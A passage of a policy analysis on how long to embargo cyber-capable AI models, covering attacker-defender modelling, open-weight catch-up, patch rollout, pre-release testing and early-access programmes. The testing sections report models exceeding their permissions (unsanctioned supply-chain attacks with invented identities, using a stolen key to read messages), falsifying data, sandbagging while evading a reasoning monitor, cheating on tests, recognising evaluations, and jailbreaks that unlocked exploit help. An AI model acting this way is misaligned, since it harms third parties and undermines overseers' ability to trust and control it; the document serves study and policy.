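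A patch protects users only once they install it. About a ninth of users do so each week, so full coverage takes nine weeks. Each week, an attacker with a working exploit can do damage in proportion to the share of users who have not installed the patch.

Landolt and colleagues find each side's best strategy by starting from the last week and working backwards. At each stage, they calculate the best actions given everything that could follow. They repeat this for every possible length of the window, subtract a penalty for each week of delay, and choose the length with the highest score.

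#### Why the gap matters

Their estimates for two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview, show how an embargo could help. The newer model raises the attacker's weekly chance of writing a working exploit from 14% to 26%, but raises the defender's chance of writing a patch only from 24% to 31%.

An action with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. Adding the average times for the steps on each side gives a rough comparison for a single flaw, leaving out the attacker's option of working from a patch:

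| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker's exploit is ready after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When the attacker and the defender both move to the newer model, the attacker's lead doubles from about one and a half weeks to three. When only the defender has it, the patch ships about one and a half weeks before the exploit is ready. Users still need time to install the patch, but the attacker has fewer weeks to attack while no users are protected.

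The full model supports the same conclusion. Landolt and colleagues gave the attacker and defender the same AI model and upgraded both together through five models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. Attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's overall result hardly changed. Protection came from the defender having a better model than the attacker.

#### What they found about length

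Landolt and colleagues tested four steps from one AI model to the next and drew 150 sets of success rates for each. With one flaw at stake, a defender-first window was the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws, depending on the step.

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the share was 95% and the median window was 12 weeks, with most of the best lengths between 9 and 15 weeks. The median was 25 weeks for the step from GPT-4o to o4-mini and 11 weeks for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so these results do not support one standard length for all models.

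With two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which reduced attack frequency from 0.34 under immediate release to 0.27. The window is probably longer because the defender has more work to do and can act on only one flaw each week. Real software companies have many teams working in parallel, but they also face far more flaws. The model covers at most three, so its results can't be used to determine whether a company with hundreds would need a longer or shorter window.

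#### How much weight the 24 weeks can bear

Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate the weekly success rates in the roles of five invented security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The estimates were based on benchmark results and descriptions of the models; no one measured the rates directly. The spread in the five personas' answers determined how much the rates varied across the 150 draws.

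The five personas are all GPT-5.1, so they can share the same mistake. If the model misjudges how much AI helps with testing patches, all the draws may be wrong in the same direction. This would matter because the rates for testing and writing patches had the greatest influence on attack success and the defender's result. The 80% to 95% therefore shows that the conclusion holds despite disagreement among the personas, but it isn't the probability that an embargo is the right choice.

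The figure for the loss caused by delay is another weak point. Landolt and colleagues had no public data for it, so they tried a range of values, looked for those at which an intermediate embargo length works best, and chose 0.05 per week from among them. On this scale, 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on entirely unpatched users. A 24-week delay therefore causes a loss of 1.2, compared with a gain of 3.48 for the defender. If the loss were more than about 0.145 per week, a 24-week embargo would be worse than immediate release, although a shorter one might still be better.

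For setting an embargo's length, the most serious omission in Landolt and colleagues' analysis is the possibility that attackers get the new ability before release, by stealing the model or using a rival's. Leaving this out would mean setting *s* to zero in Commey's formula. With *s* = 3, there is a 50% chance that attackers will have a substitute by week 12 and a 75% chance by week 24. Landolt and colleagues' result is better read as the time defenders could use if nobody else caught up.

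Some of Landolt and colleagues' simplifications favour the defender. In their model, the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has progressed, which real security teams cannot do. They also assume that every user installs the patch within 63 days, the average repair time, although many organisations normally take longer than the average. They acknowledge that nobody has checked the conversion from weekly rounds to calendar time against an actual rollout, and that the model does not provide a precise duration.

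### How quickly others catch up

Researchers usually measure catch-up time by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one, then counting the time between their releases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of around three months in October 2025, a month less than the figure in the worked example. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind on 3 December.

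These figures cover general ability, and the lag in cyber ability seems to be longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of two open-weight models. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

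AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also have no active defenders.

From these results, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It describes the lag as time for defenders who can use the best closed models to prepare. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's own cyber index. The two organisations use different tests, so the later figure does not show that the lag has started growing again.

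The lag may be even longer for the most dangerous work. A joint British and American evaluation described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at developing exploits. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month average lag, the actual average would be closer to eight months.

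A sudden improvement at the frontier also makes past averages less useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. AISI says its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

#### Rival closed models

Another closed developer can catch up much faster. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI dates GPT-5.5's jump in ability to the same month. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations.

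A second developer, OpenAI, therefore reached a similar level on these tests within weeks, so Anthropic could no longer decide alone how long to keep the ability from the public. This did not automatically give attackers a substitute, because OpenAI could still restrict access or block dangerous requests.

In the next table, the repair time stays at 63 days and only the attackers' average wait changes. The one-month wait represents a rival's early release or a leak, and the four- and seven-month waits are the ends of AISI's estimate.

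| Attackers' average wait | 30-day embargo | 90-day embargo | 168-day embargo | No end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 25% | 32% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 months | 34% | 58% | 65% | 66% |
| 7 months | 36% | 65% | 75% | 77% |

For a 30-day embargo, it makes little difference whether attackers need four months or seven to obtain a substitute. It matters more for longer embargoes, so a developer considering five or six months needs better evidence about substitutes than one considering a few weeks.

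#### From a similar model to a usable substitute

The lag between two models' releases can overstate or understate the time an attacker needs. Commey notes that the developer of Kimi K3 recommends running it on at least 64 specialised AI chips. A state agency may have them, but a small criminal group may have to wait for a smaller version or rent access. The group has a substitute only once it can use a suitable model, which may be well after the weights appear online.

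The tools around a model can shorten the wait. Riegler and colleagues built a system that combined a very small AI model with known exploits, hand-written rules for spotting flaws, and software that checks for crashes. It found all nine weaknesses they had planted in a test program. Without the hand-made parts, the same model produced no crash that confirmed any of them.

This experiment is better evidence about the tools than about the small model, and nine planted weaknesses are an easier target than an unfamiliar corporate network. Still, it shows that an attacker with good tools may be able to do a particular job with an older model that is less capable than the embargoed one. A developer should therefore estimate the catch-up time for that job as well as for general cyber ability.

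### How quickly defenders repair and install

Early access can greatly increase the number of patches a company writes. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The comparison does not separate the model's contribution from that of any additional staff or better tools. Mozilla credits both more capable models and better techniques for directing them and filtering their results.

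A sharp rise in the number of patches does not justify an equally sharp cut in the length of an embargo, because users still have to install the patches. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, largely to protect people who are slow to update. Mozilla has an established update system, so companies with older or less centralised systems may need even longer.

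The period after a fix is published but before users receive it can be especially dangerous. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before the updates reached users. A developer that counts a flaw as repaired once its fix is published would miss this risk.

Widespread discovery of flaws can also slow repairs for everyone. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosed vulnerabilities after Mythos Preview. By late October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, was describing an "onslaught" of critical disclosures and citing a newspaper report that incident responders were under strain. Neither account measures the effect on average repair times. But if early users report hundreds of flaws at once, writing and installing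 the fixes may take longer than the 63 days in the worked example.

Funding for maintainers, testing equipment and update support could make a shorter embargo sufficient, because it may save time that a better model cannot.

### A fixed date or a milestone

The simplest embargo ends on a fixed date. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, published the weights of GLM-5.3 after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks may be enough to check particular safeguards, but it is very little time to repair software. With 63-day repairs and a four-month catch-up time, Commey's formula gives a 14-day window a 19% chance of success.

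A fixed end date for the embargo helps software companies plan their work and tells other users when they will get the model. It also puts pressure on slow companies, which is one reason for the 90-day disclosure deadline in software security. But the embargo ends on that date even if the repairs are unfinished, and a developer that sets the date before seeing what early users find has to guess how much work the repairs will take.

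Commey recommends tying a defender-first window to concrete milestones instead. His examples are tested patches, protected systems, coverage of the open-source components that other software depends on, and help for organisations that could not otherwise ship a repair. The share of users who have installed a patch would be a useful addition because it measures protection directly.

Such a target should reflect how slowly the last users update. If users install a patch at a constant rate and take 63 days on average, half would have it after 44 days and about 76% after 90 days. Reaching 90% would take 145 days, and reaching 95% would take 189. Waiting for nearly everyone can therefore use up the whole head start, since attackers who wait an average of four months for a substitute would have a 70% chance of already having one by day 145.

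A milestone also needs a clear list of the software it covers. Otherwise a developer could report that 90% of browser users had updated while the weaknesses its model found in hospital equipment remained unpatched. Installations are much easier to count for a browser that contacts its maker for updates than for an industrial controller that rarely connects to the internet. Where nobody can count installations, the developer may have to rely on a sample or a less direct measure, such as confirmation from the largest operators.

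Milestones also create an incentive problem. A slow software company could delay the release for everyone, and early users may benefit from the delay because they have a powerful model that their competitors lack. Setting a latest release date would limit both problems. For example, a developer could promise to release the model once 80% of users of the listed products have installed the critical patches or after 150 days, whichever comes first.

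The developer should also state what would make it reconsider the embargo's length. Commey suggests a review when new foreign model weights appear, when the cost of running a substitute falls sharply, or when early users fail to deploy the protections they promised. A substitute in attackers' hands weakens the case for waiting, but a failure to deploy protections may justify more time if attackers still have no equivalent.

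## Testing the model during the embargo

An embargo also gives the developer time to find out whether the model itself is fit for general release, which it must do even if defenders finish their repairs on time. Testers first measure what the model can do with its safeguards switched off, then try to defeat the safeguards, and then check whether the model stays within its instructions. The developer fixes the weaknesses they find, tests the model again, and puts its decision on whether to release it in writing.

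The first two steps are already standard in the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes them in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Developers first assess the model's capabilities, then the measures meant to contain them. Their own staff do both assessments, and outside testers can support either. The check on instructions has become more important as models have begun to act for hours without supervision. For Astra, OpenAI concluded that it had to guard against harmful actions by the model as well as malicious users.

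### Measuring ability with the safeguards off

A model that refuses a question looks the same in the scores as one that doesn't know the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, below the expert level of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. Astra's real ability could therefore be on either side of the expert level.

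Testers can avoid this problem with a "helpful-only" version, which answers requests that the public version would refuse. They also need the classifiers switched off and enough computing power to let the model work for a long time. UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes the measured ability. Only seven of the twelve company policies METR compared included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing.

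The developer usually runs most of these tests because it has the model first. For Astra's cyber tests, OpenAI asked its own experts to supervise the model without giving it ideas or hints. Astra received the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke the protections of an operating system within 12 hours.

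Irregular, a security company, separately tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical, partly because of its own browser and operating-system tests. The two sets of tests used different targets, so their results don't contradict each other, but a developer relying only on Irregular's tests might have chosen a lower rating.

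For biology, OpenAI used four tests of whether a model could help novices create known threats, and Astra exceeded the warning level on three. It did not exceed the warning level on any of the four other tests, which measured whether a model could help experts design new threats, so OpenAI rated it High but not Critical. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, also tested helpful-only versions of Astra.

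Government institutes can compare models from competing companies on the same tasks. UK AISI has 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview averaged a 68.6% success rate, against 48.6% for Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, according to Digital Watch. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. It completed UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview, but ten attempts are too few to tell which model is better at it.

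High scores can also be misleading. Astra got full marks on a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In one task, however, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

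A developer should extend the embargo if these tests reveal an ability that its planned safeguards were not built to contain. It should also extend the embargo if scores are still rising when the testers run out of time or computing power, because the model may be more capable than the results show.

### Trying to defeat the safeguards

Testers then attack the version that the public would receive, with its refusals, classifiers and monitoring in place. They mainly look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that bypass the safeguards for many forbidden requests. Once somebody publishes one, people with little skill can use it.

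OpenAI replayed jailbreaks that had worked on earlier models, tried variations of them, and used AI attackers to search for new ones. One part of this search took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a common type of AI chip, counting only the model under attack. The attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which ordinary users cannot see. The old jailbreaks failed, but the search found new ones that got Astra to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against these jailbreaks.

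OpenAI also gave four private companies an interface that showed which layer of the safeguards had blocked each request. OpenAI judged each jailbreak by how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked and how well the model still worked afterwards, since a jailbreak that makes the model less capable is less useful to an attacker. None of the companies found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This is encouraging, but OpenAI set the criteria itself, and the result depends on how strict they were.

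SecureBio's results were less reassuring. Astra refused 82.9% of the biological requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered the rest, about one in six, though SecureBio has noted that such answers vary in how dangerous they are. Astra also answered fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, 95.3% compared with 99%.

Testers need to examine each form of access separately. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a working exploit as proof of a flaw under the standard safeguards, and 92% under the settings for verified defenders. A good result for the public version is therefore little evidence about what a criminal could do with a defender's stolen account.

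The clearest reason to extend an embargo at this stage is a universal jailbreak that leaves most of the model's dangerous ability intact. The developer should delay release until it has a fix and testers have tried to bypass that fix.

### Checking whether the model stays within its instructions

A model can also do damage while working for an honest user. UK AISI built a simulation to test this before Astra's release, and OpenAI published the main findings in its system card. UK AISI gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system.

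When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Some were supply-chain attacks, which hide malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra invented identities, won the trust of simulated developers with useful contributions, then tried to get malicious code accepted. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

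UK AISI then changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, and the number of runs with this behaviour fell to 2 of 500. Clear instructions helped a great deal, but a developer can't count on every customer to write them.

Astra did better in OpenAI's own tests. In one, OpenAI set very difficult hacking tasks and planted a tempting shortcut in a system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 coding tasks taken from its employees' past work. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious misbehavior, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one of the 34, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read workplace messages, although the user had only asked it to investigate duplicate notifications.

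OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, partly on the grounds that it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. On 28 September, UK AISI published a fuller account of its simulation, in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. Whether Astra was an improvement thus depended on the test. A maximum acceptable failure rate, set before testing, would have been a firmer basis for the release decision than a comparison with an older model.

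For this kind of test, outsiders need to see the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and they need enough runs to catch rare behaviour. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for company policies, would give outside evaluators access to both the model's reasoning and versions of the model with minimal safeguards. In practice, access can be incomplete. UK AISI found that summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing from up to 80% of its long simulated cyber runs.

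An embargo should continue if the model repeatedly takes serious unauthorised actions under ordinary instructions, unless the developer can show that its safeguards would stop them in time. A 12% rate in a realistic simulation seems high enough to require such evidence. OpenAI added a monitor that can pause a conversation when it detects serious misbehaviour, but acknowledges that the monitor may miss some cases or act only after harm has occurred.

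### Repair, retesting and the written decision

Under METR's template, a developer that finds an unacceptable risk adds protections, assesses the risk again, and proceeds only once it is acceptable. The amount of retesting depends on what the developer changed. If it only adjusted a classifier, testers can repeat the jailbreak tests and check that harmless requests still get through. If it retrained the model, they also need to repeat some of the ability and behaviour tests, because the training may have changed more than the developer intended.

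Replaying old attacks is a quick way to find out whether a known weakness has returned. OpenAI did this for Astra and also ran new rounds of automated attacks, which are important because attackers blocked by a repaired safeguard will change their attack.

Repairs can also make a model less useful. On OpenAI's biology tests, the share of safe responses to requests with both harmful and legitimate uses rose from 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.0% for Astra, but the share of harmless requests that the model did not wrongly refuse fell slightly, from 98.9% to 97.8%. Further tightening might cause a larger drop, so testers should measure both rates after each repair.

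The developer then writes down its decision. For Astra, OpenAI also published a summary of its internal report on the safeguards, without the details that could help attackers. Under METR's template, the developer compares the results with risk levels it defined earlier and leaves a larger safety margin where the evidence is uncertain.

Such a document is more useful if it identifies the exact model version testers examined, lists each serious failure and how it was fixed, and records the tests nobody had time to finish. Outside testers could read the document's confidential version and state publicly whether it describes their findings fairly.

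### How long the tests take

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most types of serious risk and most testing methods. AEF-1, a 2025 testing standard, says that substantially new systems often need at least that long. The blogger miclchen includes both figures in a list of testing times in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The list covers only cases in which a company or tester disclosed the time. An AI model did much of the research, and miclchen spot-checked it.

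The table lists some of these cases and the time OpenAI reports for Apollo Research's tests of Astra. Apollo Research studies deception by AI models, and CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release, with three weeks of testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
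| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

METR's access to GPT-5 appears to be the longest documented for a recent model. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so it had six days to act on those results. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much more time to develop the experiments.

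A 30-day embargo does not solve this problem, because it contains only about 21 business days (30 × 5/7 = 21.4), or fewer with public holidays. If outside testers take the recommended 20 business days, the developer has about one left to repair the model, have it retested and make a decision.

Suppose instead that a developer allows 20 business days for the first tests, 10 for repairs, 10 for retesting and 5 for the decision, for a total of 45 business days, or nine weeks. These figures are only an illustration. A developer could finish sooner if it had few problems to repair, tested safeguards and behaviour at the same time, or started with earlier versions of the model. METR's template calls for lighter tests throughout development, including each time the effective computing power used in training doubles. Early results can reveal problems before the embargo begins, but testers still have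 to check the finished model.

Besides getting access to the model, a government institute has to schedule staff, prepare secure computers and sometimes write new tests. Companies could help by giving notice before a model is ready to submit. In the United States, though, the government keeps its review framework secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much time a review needs.

### How much a clean result proves

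Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard, and the safeguard blocks them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.01. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%.

A 1% failure rate would mean about 1,000 failures in 100,000 attempts. Testers would need roughly 30,000 attempts without a failure to bring the upper limit down to one in 10,000. UK AISI's simulation with explicit instructions produced two failures in 500 runs, a rate of 0.4%, but the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be as high as 1.3%.

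The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble those the model will face in use. Three hundred slight variations of one jailbreak are closer to a single test. Real attackers also learn from failed attempts and share what works, so one successful method can make a rare model failure easy to reproduce. A developer needs many automated attempts to estimate how often ordinary failures occur, and skilled people with enough time to look for unusual attacks that the automated tests missed.

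### When the model recognises the test

Models increasingly notice that they are being tested. According to OpenAI, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples from Apollo's tests at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not regard Astra's low rate as substantial evidence about how it would behave elsewhere, because Astra so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days for testing.

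The same problem makes UK AISI's more worrying result harder to interpret. Astra often considered that the internet in the exercise might be simulated, and sometimes pointed out real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it recognized the environment as simulated, the 12% rate would overstate the danger. UK AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results. UK AISI also noted that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

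A model might also do badly on purpose to hide a dangerous ability. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it hides its abilities by choice, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that chose to. A low score on a test of dangerous ability is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, though a successful attack on a real browser is still convincing.

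Cheating can inflate a model's score. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Testers have to read the records of what a model did, since the score alone may not show whether the model solved the task or found a way round it. A three-day test leaves little time for this.

Testers may also have tested a different model from the one the public gets. Apollo worked with a near-final version of Astra, and METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5. Late training can change how a model behaves, and the public product may have different safeguards. Before release, the developer should at least repeat the most important tests on the final version.

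The tests are also risky. UK AISI disclosed that in 2026, AI agents in a cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Testers therefore need strict isolation and live supervision.

Short access periods also leave some questions unanswered. UK AISI estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems of about 31 minutes' difficulty without writing down any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. This could help a model get past monitors that rely on reading its reasoning. UK AISI did not manage to test whether Astra could do so during longer tasks with tools. If such a test is unfinished when an embargo ends, the developer can extend the embargo or release the model without the untested tools.

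## Choosing who gets early access, and what they do with it

While testers examine the model, early users can use it to search their own software for flaws. How much this helps depends on whom the developer gives access to. A company can patch only the code it maintains, and if its security is poor, an attacker may use the model through its account.

### Ranking the applicants

Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for sharing a model in a way that favours defenders over attackers. They distinguish three approaches:

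| Approach | Abilities it suits | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Modest ones, especially if open-weight models already match them | Everyone, with discounts or technical help for important defenders |
| Manage access | Ones that carry a medium or high risk but are very useful for defence | Verified users, with fewer restrictions for the most trusted |
| Deny by default | The most dangerous, such as those that would give a criminal group the hacking skill of a state | A few closely monitored defenders or, in the extreme, only the developer and governments |

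An embargo that allows some early users falls under managed access or, if there are very few of them, denial by default. To choose between the two, the developer tests the model on several kinds of hacking work and uses the highest score. A model that writes exploits as well as a government agency therefore needs the strictest treatment, even if it is ordinary at most other kinds of hacking.

The developer then compares applicants on how much depends on them and how well they could use and protect the model. Makers of operating systems, cloud companies and large security firms usually do well on both, so they get access first. A single software fix from Apple, for example, can reach more than two billion devices.

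Power and water companies matter as much, but many run decades-old equipment and employ few people who could work with an AI model. Attackers also often get in through careless settings. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, the intruders used a remote-access account that had no second login check, and a model that finds software flaws would not have prevented that. These companies may gain more if their equipment suppliers and security contractors get the model. Alternatively, the developer can run simulated attacks on the companies' networks and give them the results, so they never hold an account that somebody could steal.

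Independent researchers and universities often work on open-source software that nobody pays to secure. But vetting them is slow because there are so many, and they would probably be the first to lose access if a model turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

Advocates of differential access also suggest that developers agree on a standard head start, for example 90 days in which major software makers use a new model to look for flaws in their own systems. Ninety days is also the usual deadline for disclosing a vulnerability, but that deadline runs from the day somebody finds or reports a flaw, while the head start runs from the day the software maker gets the model. A software maker that finds a flaw on day 60 would have only 30 days to fix it before the model becomes public.

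### Checking identity, purpose and use

An application should state who will use the model and for what. The developer can confirm that the organisation legally exists, review its security practices and past breaches, and check the backgrounds of the staff who will log in. Those staff then sign in with a physical security key as well as a password. For the most dangerous models, the developer may allow access only from secured terminals in a controlled building. Approval can end once the user finishes a specific job, such as patching one program.

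Purpose is harder to check than identity, because a team testing its employer's network does much the same things as a criminal breaking in. Applicants could list the code and network addresses they own or have permission to test, and the developer could compare this list with what the model does for them.

That requires logs, which can record when an account is active, how much it uses the model, which tools it requests and, in the strictest programmes, every request and answer. Early users have good reasons to keep some of this private, since the logs may contain customers' data, details of their defences and unfixed flaws. A cloud company may be especially reluctant to show its weaknesses to an AI developer that competes with it. An independent body could do the vetting and hold the logs instead of the developer. Software could also scan the logs in an isolated part of a processor, so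 that people read them only if the scan finds something suspicious.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

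The partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own code and in open-source code, and staging break-ins to test their systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

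The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) came after 45 days and reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two releases earlier.

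These numbers are impressive, but only Mozilla's is a count of repairs. The update does not report how many of their 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. It does include some indirect signs of faster repair, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet security requirements before getting the model, but the announcement does not list those requirements.

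The programme changed again on 6 October, when Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access. Security teams can apply for the level that fits their work, and the Glasswing partners move to the one called Specialized Access. In six months, Anthropic went from something close to denial by default, with about 50 invited organisations, to managed access with applications. In June it had concluded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber abilities.

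### From a reported flaw to an installed patch

The best public record of repairs concerns open-source software, which Anthropic itself searched for flaws. Claude first produces a list of possible flaws. For some of them, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the flaw before anyone reports it to the program's maintainers. But by November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The maintainers then write and publish a patch, which protects users only once they install it.

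Coopersmith (2026) recorded the number of flaws that Anthropic had reported and the number that maintainers had patched by 22 May in a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026) gives the figures for 2 November. The table also includes the number of possible flaws, which covers Mythos Preview for May and all Claude models for November.

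| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Patches installed by users | No count | No count |

False alarms are probably not the main reason for the drop, although the unchecked reports may contain some. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed. Anthropic says it and the firms know of many real bugs they have not yet had the capacity to report.

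Repair is the more serious bottleneck. In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and the number of reports was overloading maintainers who already had too much to do. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

By November, the age of the reports explained much less. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no patch more than five months later. The real share is uncertain because Anthropic may have missed some unannounced repairs and the May total may include duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company later found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them. But the number of reported flaws without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to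 4,458, so reports were arriving much faster than maintainers could deal with them.

Anthropic said that high and critical flaws take two weeks to patch on average, but at the time maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws it had reported. The average presumably covers only those 75 and leaves out the slow cases, which would make it a poor basis for setting the length of an embargo.

Companies that fix their own code can patch it much faster than open-source projects can. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a tool for scanning and repairing code, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7, a model already on general release. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open-source fixes usually depending on volunteers. This suggests that open-source software would benefit more from additional people to fix flaws than from a better model for finding them.

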